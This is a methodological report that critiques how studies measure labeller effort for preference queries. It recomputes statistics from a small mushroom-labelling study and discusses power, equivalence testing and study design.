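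Cheng and colleagues suggest using the 10% time to set pay. At $12 an hour, a task with a 10% time of 5.5 seconds would pay 1.8 cents, but a worker who takes the usual 10.9 seconds would earn only about $6 an hour (this report's calculation). The 10% time is useful for comparing two designs, but an employer who bases pay on it assumes that people can work at that speed all day and never double-check an answer.

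### Which measure matches workers' own ranking?

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ten common crowdsourcing tasks, which they asked workers to rank by difficulty. The table lists the tasks in the workers' order, from easiest to hardest.

| Workers' rank | Task | Error-time area, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer a yes/no question about an image | 1.6 |
| 2 | Rate agreement on a scale | 1.9 |
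| 3 | Choose a category | 2.0 |
| 4 | Type a tag for an image | 2.9 |
| 5 | Copy a phrase exactly | 7.6 |
| 6 | Find a spelling error | 3.9 |
| 7 | Correct a word | 4.3 |
| 8 | Add two numbers | 4.9 |
| 9 | Describe an image | 7.8 |
| 10 | Search for an answer online | 11.7 |

The two orders differ only in the position of copying. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Ten tasks form 45 pairs. Ranking by error-time area puts 42 of them in the same order as the workers' ranking and reverses the other 3, so tau is (42 − 3)/45 = 0.87.

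The 10% time and the workers' estimates of how long each task had taken both scored 0.82, only one pair worse. A researcher who only wants to rank tasks could therefore ask people how long each one seemed to take and do almost as well without imposing time limits.

NASA-TLX and the actual time without a limit did less well, with values no higher than 0.78. Cheng and colleagues say that NASA-TLX distinguished poorly between the easy tasks. They also tried relative subjective duration, a measure that Czerwinski, Horvitz and Cutrell (2001) introduced in *Subjective Duration Assessment*. It compares estimated with actual time, because people tend to overestimate how long a task took if they had to break it off and underestimate it if they finished. This measure also did poorly, because a small error in the estimate is a large fraction of a task that lasts only a few seconds.

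Market price scored 0.66. To find it, the researchers offered workers 10 cents for up to 40 repetitions of a task and looked for the largest number that at least 90% would accept. Several tasks had the same price. Finding each price took 18 hours and cost about $12, while an error-time curve for a two-cent task cost less than $5. Prices also depend on what other work is available, so a low price may only mean that workers had no better options.

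The disagreement about copying shows that people don't find every second of work equally hard. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues hid the question after a time limit but gave workers unlimited time to answer. Workers needed to see the two numbers for about a second to add them, and a phrase for more than five seconds to copy it. The researchers suggest that adding feels harder because it involves more thinking, even though copying takes longer. A formula that combined the error-time area with these viewing times raised tau to 0.90. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the formula had several adjustable parts and was fitted to only ten tasks.

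The measures can also give different answers about which version of a task is easier. Cheng and colleagues compared typing a tag for an image with picking one from a list of 16. Without a time limit, workers took 6.9 seconds to type a tag and 6.4 to pick one. But the 10% time was shorter for typing, at 4.2 seconds against 5.0. Workers also ranked typing as easier than picking, even from a list of eight, yet they wanted more money for typing. Perhaps they considered the physical work of typing when setting a price but not when judging difficulty, although the study doesn't test this.

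### Preferences without a correct answer

An error-time curve requires correct answers, but a preference query usually has none. Cheng and colleagues tried two substitutes. One counts an answer as an error if the same worker gives a different answer later, when there is no time limit. The other counts how many different answers workers give to the same question. They tested both on 40 workers with three objective tasks and three subjective ones, such as choosing the emotion that best fits the worker's impression of an image.

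For the objective tasks, both substitutes ranked the tasks in the same order as the correct answers did. Across all six tasks, the substitute based on disagreement between workers matched the workers' ranking fairly well (tau = 0.87). NASA-TLX and plain time matched it equally well, so the more elaborate method had no advantage here. The substitute based on repeated answers reached only 0.60, though with six tasks that difference amounts to two of the 15 pairs of tasks.

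For preference queries, labellers' consistency with their own earlier answers is a more sensible substitute for accuracy than agreement between labellers, even though it is less successful. Two labellers who disagree about a mushroom or a chatbot answer may have different tastes, and more time won't make them agree. A labeller who contradicts their own earlier answer is more likely to have made a mistake.

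Close pairs would still be a problem. In the earlier example of repeated answers, a labeller who guesses contradicts themselves 50% of the time, and one with a mild preference does so 37.5% of the time. The curve can therefore fall by only 12.5 percentage points (author's own arithmetic), and a researcher would need many answers to see its shape. If the options are long texts, each time limit also has to allow for reading, and people may remember the pair when they see it again.

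A simpler version would suit most studies of preference queries. To find out whether FARPLS needs its extra time, a researcher could give users of FARPLS and users of the conventional interface the same time limit, such as 12 seconds per pair. If FARPLS users were still more consistent, its features would be helping them judge and not just making them look for longer. Repeating the test with a 16-second limit would show whether users of the conventional interface become as consistent when they have more time. Neither comparison would measure frustration, which a time limit might well increase.

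### How closely do the measures usually agree?

Usability researchers have studied whether such measures agree for longer than researchers who work on preference queries. They distinguish effectiveness (such as few errors), efficiency (such as speed) and satisfaction (such as liking the interface). Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, calculated the correlations among these three from the raw data of 73 studies. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for those correlations.

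| Measures | Correlation | Chance that the better of two people on one measure is also better on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 ± 0.059 | 58% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 ± 0.064 | 56% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 ± 0.062 | 55% |

The last column is the author's own calculation and assumes that the measures follow bell curves. A random guess would be right 50% of the time, so knowing who worked faster barely helps a researcher predict who was more satisfied. Hornbæk and Law also found that task complexity made no difference to these correlations.

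Sauro and Lewis reached a different conclusion in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009). In data from 90 usability tests, they found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between measures of the same task. They argue that the measures reflect a general quality of usability with an objective and a subjective side. The correlations were weaker when they used people's satisfaction with the whole test instead of with each task.

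Hornbæk and Law's analysis drew on published scientific work, while the later one used tests from industry, according to the handbook chapter *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021). *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* describes the relation between efficiency and satisfaction as still debated. But the effect of asking about each task separately makes sense, because a rating of a whole session mixes easy and hard tasks and so can't follow the time spent on any one of them. This is another reason to ask about effort after individual queries, as Bıyık and colleagues did.

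Random error also lowers correlations. If half of the variation in each of two measures is random, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2 (author's own arithmetic). Single rating items and ten repeated pairs per person both give noisy measurements, so some of the apparent disagreement between measures in labelling studies is probably due to measurement error.

Even a strong correlation between two measures across people wouldn't let a researcher use one in place of the other to compare interfaces. Among people who use the same interface, those who struggle may well take longer and report more effort. But a new interface can add time for everyone without adding effort, for instance by making them watch a preview.

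### Reading a disagreement

Most disagreements have more than one plausible explanation, and a researcher can often tell them apart with a small addition to the study.

| Result for the new interface | What it can mean | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, but more consistent | It gives people useful information, or it makes them take more care | Set the same time limit for both interfaces |
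| Slower, but less effort | The extra time contains pauses, or the session is too short for people to mind | Run a longer session and ask which interface they would continue with |
| Faster, but more effort | People have to think harder or feel rushed | Let them control the pace |
| More consistent, but no more confident | People don't notice their own mistakes, or the study is too small to detect a change in confidence | Ask them to predict how many of their answers will match |
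| More confident, but no more consistent | The interface is reassuring without being helpful | Test the labels against a known or assigned preference |
| More effort, with equal time and consistency | People are working harder to maintain their standard | See whether quality falls or people quit later on |

When a study finds a significant difference in time but not in effort, the two measures may still agree, because effort may also have differed without the study detecting it.

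With several measures, researchers can also choose the one that makes their interface look best. Each added measure raises the risk of a false positive, as each of the six TLX questions does. Lyu and colleagues compared their two groups on 17 measures. If these were independent and the new interface changed nothing, the chance that at least one significantly favoured it would be about 35% (this report's calculation). Researchers can avoid this by deciding before the study which measure matters most and how much extra time or effort a given improvement in the labels would justify.

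## What twelve people per group can show

Choosing the main measure in advance doesn't help much if too few people provide the data. Peng and colleagues had only 12 people per group in their mushroom study, yet they use it to support the strong claim that a much richer query puts no significant extra effort on labellers. They also report enough detail for a reader to redo most of the statistics.

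### The study

Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants needed an approval rating above 95%, spoke English as a primary language and lived mainly in the UK or the US. Twelve answered plain comparisons between two mushrooms. Another twelve answered feature queries, which also asked which mushroom was better on each feature. The last twelve answered the richest query, which added a written description of the features that mattered. Everyone answered 30 queries.

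The researchers gave participants six reward functions to use instead of their own tastes, with five queries for each, and trained them to calculate a mushroom's score. Suppose green is worth 2 points, tall is worth −1 and nothing else counts. A tall green mushroom then scores 1 and a short brown one scores 0, so the green one is the right answer. Two functions used all six features, two used three features, and two used only one.

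At the end, Peng and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three were that it was hard to choose the better mushroom (Q1), that the participant had been able to communicate accurately which one was best (Q2), and that preferences were fairly easy to describe (Q3). Q4 was the item about frustration with labelling.

The researchers also recorded each person's total time. They compared each richer query with plain comparisons, using t-tests they describe as one-tailed, or one-sided. A t-value is the difference between two group means divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between such groups. The table gives every result as printed, assuming the first of the two accuracy results belongs to feature queries.

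| Outcome | Feature query against comparison | Richest query against comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating accurately (Q2) | t(11) = −1.81, p = .08 | t(11) = 0.29, p = .77 |
| Finding it challenging to describe preferences (also labelled Q2) | t(11) = 2.31, p = .02 | t(11) = 0.16, p = .43 |
| Frustration (Q4) | t(11) = −3.07, p = .01 | t(11) = −0.87, p = .19 |
| Total time | t(11) = −1.86, p = .03 | t(11) = −0.24, p = .41 |

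Feature queries took longer, frustrated people more and made it harder for them to describe their preferences. The richest query did not differ significantly from plain comparisons on any measure. In their introduction, Peng and colleagues say the study verifies that such rich queries "do not significantly increase user effort".

### What the study did well

Peng and colleagues tested their whole method on real people by training reward models on the participants' answers. As in their earlier simulations, the richest query gave the most accurate models, especially when few features mattered. Few researchers who propose a new query also measure its burden. Peng and colleagues did, and they published their survey questions and exact results for differences that weren't significant. They also reported that feature queries, which are part of their own method, were slower and more frustrating.

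Because the researchers assigned the reward functions, every query had a right answer. Counting the wrong labels in each group would have been a useful check on the accuracy ratings, but they report no such count. The error bands on their learning curves show variation across five training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change with 12 other people.

The assigned functions may also have made the richer queries look easier than they would be in practice. To choose the better mushroom, a participant had to look up the points for each feature and add them. Someone who has done this already knows which mushroom has the better colour and which has the better smell, so the six extra questions take little more than six clicks. The description is just as easy, because the function shows which features count. People who judge by their own taste may never have thought about the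 features separately, so each extra question could take them considerable effort.

### Errors in the printed results

The number in brackets after each t is the degrees of freedom, which determines how large t must be to count as significant. For two independent groups, it is the total number of people minus two, so it should be 22. Eleven would be right if the same 12 people had used both interfaces. The p-values suggest that the calculation was correct and only the label is wrong. A t of 1.81 gives the printed two-tailed p of .08 with 22 degrees of freedom, but .10 with 11 (author's own arithmetic).

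Peng and colleagues announced one-tailed tests. The time results and most of the others match such tests, but both accuracy results match two-tailed ones. This affects the conclusions about feature queries. Their absolute t-values were 1.81 for accuracy and 1.86 for time, so the evidence for a difference is almost equally strong. Yet the researchers report no significant difference in accuracy and say that people took longer. With two-tailed tests for both, neither difference would be significant (p = .08 for each, calculated for this report).

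The second outcome labelled Q2 is probably Q3. The t-values for time and frustration are negative, and the text says that feature queries took longer and frustrated people more, so the researchers apparently subtracted the feature-query mean from the comparison mean. The positive t of 2.31 would then mean that people who answered plain comparisons gave the higher rating. That fits Q3, "Describing my preferences was relatively easy", but would contradict the text if the item were Q1, "Choosing the best mushroom was challenging". If the outcome is Q3, there is no printed result for Q1, the item that comes closest to measuring how hard the work was.

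If the rule for reading the signs also holds for accuracy, people who answered feature queries felt better able to communicate than those who answered plain comparisons, though the difference narrowly missed significance. The text doesn't mention this. The extra questions may have both annoyed and reassured people.

The version published at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, has the same degrees of freedom, labels and p-values. A workshop version has the same numbers, but in it Peng and colleagues write that participants felt "equally able" to communicate. In the ICML version they report only that there was no significant difference, which is more accurate.

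None of the versions gives group means, standard deviations or confidence intervals for the survey or the task times. Readers can't tell whether typical frustration was 2 or 5 out of 7, or whether the task took ten minutes or an hour. They also can't check whether the frustration ratings clustered at the bottom of the scale, where t-tests are least reliable.

### How large could the differences be?

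The t-values do allow a reader to recover the standardised difference d, which is the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. For two groups of 12,

d = t × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.41 × t

standard error of d ≈ √(1/6 + d²/48)

For frustration with the richest query, the absolute value of t is 0.87, so d is 0.36 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.45 to 1.16. The next table shows the same calculation for all eight results (author's own arithmetic). Positive numbers mean that the richer query did worse than plain comparisons.

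| Outcome | Feature query, d (95% interval) | Richest query, d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating accurately | −0.74 (−1.57 to 0.09) | 0.12 (−0.68 to 0.92) |
| Ease of describing preferences | 0.94 (0.10 to 1.79) | 0.07 (−0.74 to 0.87) |
| Frustration | 1.25 (0.38 to 2.13) | 0.36 (−0.45 to 1.16) |
| Total time | 0.76 (−0.07 to 1.59) | 0.10 (−0.70 to 0.90) |

The intervals for the richest query are very wide. If the frustration ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the same as the mental challenge ratings in the FARPLS study, the richest query could have lowered frustration by up to 0.7 points or raised it by up to 1.7. If the standard deviation of the times was a third of the mean, as it was for FARPLS's conventional interface, the richest query could have been up to 23% faster or up to 30% slower (author's arithmetic), which is a large difference for an employer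 who pays by the hour.

A result that is "not significant" doesn't show that there is no effect. The test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. The time data for the richest query wouldn't be surprising in that case, but they also wouldn't be surprising if the true difference were 0.76. That is the estimate for feature queries, which the researchers do describe as taking longer.

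### What the study could have detected

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 12 people per group, a one-tailed test reaches 80% power only if the difference (d) is at least about 1.05 standard deviations, and a two-tailed test only if it is at least about 1.20. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, these differences are about 1.6 and 1.8 points. The table shows the power for some other differences (author's own arithmetic).

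| True difference, d | Power with 12 per group, one-tailed | Power with 12 per group, two-tailed | People per group for 80% power, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 8% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 22% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 47% | 26 |
| 1.2 | 89% | 80% | 12 |

If the richest query really raised frustration by half a standard deviation, the study's one-tailed test for extra burden would have missed the increase about two times in three. A two-tailed test would have missed it nearly four times in five. The one-tailed test made extra burden easier to detect, so choosing it worked against the researchers' own method.

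Power calculations are most useful before a study, when the researcher can still recruit more people. *Reporting Power Analyses* describes two kinds. In an a priori analysis, the researcher picks an effect size and works out how many people are needed. In a sensitivity power analysis, the number of people is fixed and the researcher works out which effects the study could detect. The 1.05 and 1.20 above come from a sensitivity analysis and don't depend on the study's results.

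Researchers sometimes instead calculate power from the difference they observed. For frustration with the richest query, this gives a power of 21% (author's arithmetic). That figure adds no information beyond the p-value of .19, because both come from the same t-value. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that researchers often use such calculations to explain away nonsignificant results.

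*Reporting Power Analyses* also warns against taking the expected effect from a single earlier study, since small studies with interesting results tend to overestimate effects. In one of its examples, an experiment on how melodies affect infants, the researchers took an effect of 0.54 from a similar experiment and calculated that 32 infants would give 84% power. If the true effect had been half as large, their power would have been only 32% (author's own arithmetic).

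### Do the two richer queries differ?

Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. Their evidence is that feature queries did significantly worse than plain comparisons, while the richest query did not do significantly worse. But they did not test the two richer queries against each other.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, explain why that matters. When one estimate is significant and another is not, the gap between them can still easily be due to chance, because the error in each estimate adds to the uncertainty about the gap. This is a further problem, beyond the arbitrariness of the 5% threshold.

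If both richer queries were equally burdensome, each with a true d of 0.5, exactly one would test as significantly worse than comparisons about 30% of the time with 12 people per group and one-tailed tests (author's own arithmetic). A researcher who relied on the two test results would then report a difference between the queries that didn't exist.

If all three groups had the same standard deviation, we can estimate the missing test by subtracting one t-value from the other. For time, t was 1.86 for feature queries and 0.24 for the richest query, so the test between them would give t = 1.62 and a two-tailed p of .12. The estimated difference is 0.66 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.16 to 1.48. The study therefore doesn't show that the richest query is faster than the feature query.

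The evidence is a little stronger for the ratings. The same subtraction gives t = 2.20 for frustration and t = 2.15 for the ease of describing preferences, both with p = .04. But if the signs mean what they seem to, the accuracy ratings point the other way, with people who wrote descriptions feeling less able to communicate than people who answered only the feature queries (t = 2.10, p = .05). None of these results would be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and all of them depend on equal standard deviations, which nobody can check without the data (author's own arithmetic throughout).

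The direction of the time difference is also odd. According to the study's description, the third group did everything the second group did and also wrote descriptions. With six features per mushroom, the first group made 30 choices, the second made 210, and the third made 210 and wrote 30 descriptions (calculated for this report). Yet the third group took hardly any longer than the first. Writing descriptions may have helped people organise the rest of the task, or the third group may simply have included more quick and patient people, which can easily happen with 12 people per group.

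### Eight tests, four outcomes

Comparing two richer queries on four reported outcomes takes eight tests, which raises the risk of a false alarm, as the six TLX questions do. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34% (author's own arithmetic). But they all use the same comparison group, and people who are frustrated probably also find the task difficult, so the true chance is likely lower, though still well above 5%.

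The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests, a result needs a p-value below .00625. The extra frustration with feature queries meets this threshold, because a t of 3.07 with 22 degrees of freedom gives a one-tailed p of .003 and a two-tailed p of .006. The other two significant results do not meet it (author's own arithmetic). The extra frustration is thus the best-supported finding in the survey, though Peng and colleagues mention it only in passing.

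However, correcting for multiple comparisons does not support the claim about the richest query. The correction requires stronger evidence of a difference, so it makes "no significant increase" more likely. A researcher who wants to show that a query is harmless could get that result by measuring more outcomes, recruiting fewer people and correcting strictly.

One-tailed tests have a similar weakness when researchers use them selectively. They are reasonable if only an increase in burden matters and the researcher chose the direction beforehand, but picking the number of tails after seeing the results can turn a p of .08 into .04. There is no sign that Peng and colleagues did this. They may have used two-tailed tests for accuracy because a richer query could plausibly make people feel either more or less accurate. A sentence explaining the choice, ideally in a plan published before the study,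 would have settled the question.

### Why significant results from small groups are too large

Low power also exaggerates the differences a study finds. With 12 people per group, a one-tailed test is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.70. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result therefore overestimates it by at least 40%.

Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant results across many hypothetical repetitions of the study, divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it starts to become a problem when power falls below 50%. For one-tailed tests with 12 people per group, the ratio is about 1.3 if the true d is 0.8, 2.0 if it is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.2 (author's own arithmetic).

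The estimate of 1.25 for frustration with feature queries is thus probably too high, though feature queries may well be more frustrating. A follow-up study planned around a d of 1.25 would need only about 12 people per group for 80% power, but its actual power would probably be lower. Planning for a d of 0.5 or 0.8 would be safer.

When power falls below about 10%, even the direction of a significant result becomes unreliable. If the true d is 0.2 and there are 12 people per group, about one in eight significant two-tailed results is in the wrong direction (author's calculation).

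Larger samples can also give misleading results if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin developed their method in response to a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and everyone else 48% of the time (p = .015). Earlier research suggests that real differences in the share of daughters are usually below one or two percentage points, and Gelman and Carlin expected the effect of attractiveness to be well under one. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that study would overestimate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

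The method depends on a plausible guess about the true effect, which has to come from outside the study. There is little evidence on which to base that guess for preference queries. The FARPLS figures imply a d of about 0.2 for mental challenge and nearly 1 for time (author's own arithmetic), but one study of robot videos is weak evidence about effects in a study of mushrooms. The gap between the two values does suggest that a group large enough for measuring time can be far too small for measuring effort.

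Researchers also disagree somewhat about how seriously to take these calculations. Gelman (2016) says in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* that he wouldn't typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. He has since described their value as partly rhetorical. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommends doing the calculations both before and after collecting data. Lakens has a point about the mixed message, but the calculations are still valid for anyone who reports significance, as nearly everyone who studies preference queries does.

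### Testing whether a difference is small enough

A researcher who wants to claim that a richer query adds no meaningful burden needs an equivalence test. The usual version works as follows.

1. Before the study, the researcher chooses limits within which a difference would be too small to matter, such as a d between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. One test checks whether the difference is significantly below the upper limit.
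3. Another test checks whether it is significantly above the lower limit.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can claim equivalence. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

With 12 people per group, the standard error of d is 0.41, so a limit of 0.5 is 1.22 standard errors away from zero. For frustration with the richest query, the observed difference is 0.87 standard errors. The test against the upper limit is therefore

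t = 0.87 − 1.22 = −0.35, p = .36

For time, it gives t = 0.24 − 1.22 = −0.98 and p = .17. Neither result comes close to showing equivalence. Even identical group averages would have given t = −1.22, and significance requires −1.72 (author's own arithmetic). The study was therefore too small to support its claim about effort with these limits, whatever its participants had said.

A researcher needs about 70 people per group for 80% power when the true difference is zero. If a richer query is slightly worse (d = 0.2), the number rises to about 140, because the true difference is closer to the limit. Narrowing the limits to ±0.2 would require about 430 per group even if there were no true difference (author's own arithmetic).

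Often only the upper limit matters, because nobody would reject a new query for being less frustrating to labellers. Testing against that limit alone, which is called a non-inferiority test, reduces the requirement to about 50 people per group.

A claim about effort in general has to cover several outcomes. If a researcher claims that a query makes none of four outcomes meaningfully worse or better, all four have to pass. This doesn't require a correction for false alarms, because the claim fails if any one outcome fails. But with 70 people per group, each outcome has an 80% chance of passing, so if the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four pass is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. Raising that to 80% takes roughly 100 people per group (author's own arithmetic).

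Choosing the limits is a judgement about what matters, not a statistical one. Many people would accept a difference of half a standard deviation in frustration, which is about 0.75 points on the scale in the earlier example. The same limit for time could allow 17% more hours, which many employers wouldn't accept. It makes more sense to set the limit for time as a percentage, based on how much extra time the better labels are worth.

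### In defence of small studies

Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, argues against making large groups a general requirement in human–robot interaction. She criticizes a guide for experimenters whose example study calls for 64 people per condition. She points out that many workplaces have fewer employees than that, and a school class has only 20 to 30 children. She argues that researchers who need such numbers will end up in the laboratory, studying volunteers who like new technology and have nothing else to do. She can't think of any study in the field with that many people per condition, but can think of many that taught researchers something.

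She also doubts that replication should be the priority. The results of many experiments would change with a different population, task or explanation, so a precise estimate from one setting may not be worth obtaining. Even with 200 people per group, the mushroom study wouldn't show how burdensome feature queries are for someone comparing two long chatbot answers.

Her practical objections are much weaker for online labelling, where it is easier to add participants than in a study with a real robot in a care home. Increasing each of the three groups from 12 to 64 would take 156 more people. Paying them $16 an hour for half an hour each would cost about $1,250 before platform fees (author's own arithmetic).

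In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) say small studies are defensible when suitable participants are rare, or when the study explores a new idea before a larger one. They think exploratory and purely descriptive studies don't need a power analysis, but researchers who test hypotheses should report the power, explain why they couldn't recruit more people and avoid strong claims. Small studies also raise an ethical concern, because participants give their time to a study that may not be able to answer its question. In very large online studies, by contrast, even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

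Few researchers in the field follow this advice. Bartlett and colleagues found 68 papers from the conferences HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019 that reported experiments with people. Only five, all from HRI, mentioned a power analysis. Two of the five did the analysis after the experiment, so only three used it to plan the sample. One of those three recruited 49 people, although Bartlett's table lists its required number as up to 250. The other two recruited more than they needed. Some researchers may have calculated power without reporting it, but it seems unlikely that most did.

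By these standards, the mushroom study is a good pilot. It showed that people can answer the richest query and that a reward model can learn from the answers. It also gave a useful warning that feature queries may frustrate people. Its claim about effort would be justified if it were limited to finding no evidence of a large increase.

Researchers can also combine small studies. Six studies with 12 people per group contain about as much information as one with 72 per group, provided that they ask the same questions about similar tasks. That would be enough for the equivalence test with limits of ±0.5. This works only if researchers publish their non-significant results in full, as Peng and colleagues did, because an average of significant results alone would also be exaggerated. If later researchers also had the group means and standard deviations, they could combine the results in points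 and minutes, which are easier to convert into a cost than d.

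## Different people or the same people: how study design changes the answer

When a separate group of 12 people uses each interface, as in the mushroom study, one group may by chance include more people who find everything tiring. A researcher can remove most of this noise by having the same people use every interface, but then the interface they use first may change how they experience the next one.

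### Ratings without a shared yardstick

Someone who rates effort as 4 out of 7 has to compare the work with something, and in a between-subjects study each participant chooses that reference point alone. A person who has just answered 30 plain comparisons may think of other clicking tasks, while a person who has just written 30 descriptions may think of other writing tasks. Both may find their own task average and answer 4, even if both would have rated the descriptions as harder after trying the two tasks.

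Birnbaum gave the best-known demonstration of this problem in 1999. He had separate groups rate the size of either 9 or 221 on a scale from 1 (very very small) to 10 (very very large), and the group that saw 9 gave higher ratings. Birnbaum argued that people compared 9 with small numbers and 221 with three-digit numbers, so 9 seemed large and 221 seemed small.

The example is flawed. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated it with 444 online workers and got the same result on the original scale, 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. The order reversed when people answered with a slider that showed no numbers (2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221) and when they used a scale from 1 to 1,000. On the original scale, more than half of those who saw 9 answered 9, apparently because they confused the numbers on the scale with the numbers they were supposed to compare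 9 with.

But Leong and colleagues also found cases that this confusion can't explain. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The minus sign presumably makes people think of negative numbers, among which −2 is fairly large. So Birnbaum's warning is still valid, although his own example mostly doesn't hold up.

For labelling studies, the results suggest that comparing separate groups can still reveal a big difference in burden, just as people on the slider rated 221 above 9. Small differences are less reliable, and recruiting more people doesn't help, because a larger group would judge by the same wrong standard. A researcher could have everyone rate the same short practice task first, so that all participants have at least one comparison in common.

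### What pairing removes

Suppose six people rate their workload from 0 to 100 after using interface A and again after using interface B. The ratings are invented.

| Person | Interface A | Interface B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| 6 | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Mean | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 14.5 | 14.9 | 8.9 |

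If twelve different people had given these ratings, a t-test would not find a significant difference (t = 1.18, p = .27). Person 6 gives high ratings to everything and person 1 gives a low rating to A, and this variation between people makes the 10-point gap hard to detect. Subtracting one of each person's ratings from the other removes their habit of rating high or low. The paired t-test uses only these differences, shown in the last column, and gives t = 2.76 and p = .04.

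How much pairing helps depends on the correlation ρ between a person's two scores. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations for the two interfaces, then

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

In the table, ρ is 0.82, so the variance is 210 + 221 − 352 = 79, and its square root is the 8.9 in the last column. With separate groups, the 352 is not subtracted, so the variance is 431. The arithmetic throughout this example is the author's own.

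A study can need far fewer participants if each person uses both interfaces. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 128 people in two separate groups. When the same people use both interfaces, it takes about 65 if the correlation between each person's two scores (ρ) is 0, 34 if it is 0.5 and 15 if it is 0.8 (author's own arithmetic). The number falls by about half even without any correlation because everyone provides two scores.

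### How one interface affects the next

*Within-Subjects Designs*, a 1976 article by Greenwald, groups the disadvantages under practice, sensitisation and carry-over. All three are likely in labelling studies.

Practice makes the second interface seem easier than it is, because people already know what the robot is supposed to do and what a bad answer looks like, but fatigue makes it seem harder.

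The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half of the participants start with one interface and half with the other. Suppose someone who has used neither interface would rate comparisons at 40 and feature queries at 45, and that practice lowers the second rating by 8 in either order. People who start with comparisons rate them at 40 and feature queries at 37, so feature queries look 3 points easier. People who start with feature queries rate them at 45 and comparisons at 32, so feature queries look 13 points harder. The average of −3 and 13 is 5, the true difference between the interfaces.

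This works only if the effect is equally strong in both orders. Feature queries might teach people what to look for and make later comparisons 12 points easier, while comparisons might make later feature queries only 4 points easier. The measured differences would then be 17 and 1, and their average would be 9, almost double the true value of 5 (author's arithmetic). Greenwald recommends leaving more time between treatments, but that won't help if the learning is permanent. Comparing only the interface each person used first is also useful because it avoids carry-over, but it brings back the noise of a between-subjects study.

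With four interfaces there are 24 possible orders, too many for a small study. A Williams Latin square needs only four, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each interface appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once.

Sensitisation means that people notice the difference between treatments because they experience both. They may then guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly to be polite, or they may exaggerate the contrast. Someone who would give either interface a 4 on its own might give one a 3 and the other a 5 after using both, to record that they noticed a difference. Counterbalancing can't correct this, because it happens in both orders. The researcher can try to hide the difference, as Bıyık and colleagues did, or vary irrelevant features to distract from the important one.

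Greenwald points out that a between-subjects study doesn't remove context, since using a single interface is a context too. He recommends choosing the design that most resembles the situation the researcher wants to know about. A between-subjects study better matches a contractor who will use one interface for months and never see another, while a within-subjects study better matches an engineer who tries three labelling tools before choosing one. In the engineer's case, the exaggerated contrast is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

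Economists have also discussed this choice. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* describes separate groups as the traditional design in experimental economics and argues for weighing both designs each time. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012) describe some experiments in which the two designs gave the same result and others in which they didn't, so a researcher can't assume that a finding from one design would hold in the other.

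### Who is left at the end

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start of a study. If more people quit one group than the other, the groups may no longer be similar at the end.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of participants dropped out of online experiments based on standard methods in social psychology. Ignoring the dropouts would have led to false results, including that recalling a few happy events takes considerably more effort than recalling many. Presumably those who struggled to think of many events had given up, and the rest found it easy.

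Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, describes two more of their experiments. In one, 198 people stated their views on gun control, and half also had to explain them in writing. Of those who had to write, 36% quit, while nobody in the other group did. Most of the quitters opposed gun control, so the remaining writers seemed to have become more favourable to it.

In the other experiment, people who imagined using eyeliner weighed about 23 pounds less than people who imagined using aftershave. Collins attributes the gap to the share of women, who made up 43% of the remaining eyeliner group and 30% of the aftershave group. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average woman would have to weigh 177 pounds less than the average man to produce a gap that large (author's own arithmetic). The groups must have differed in other ways too, which shows how hard it is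 to correct such a comparison by adjusting for one or two known characteristics.

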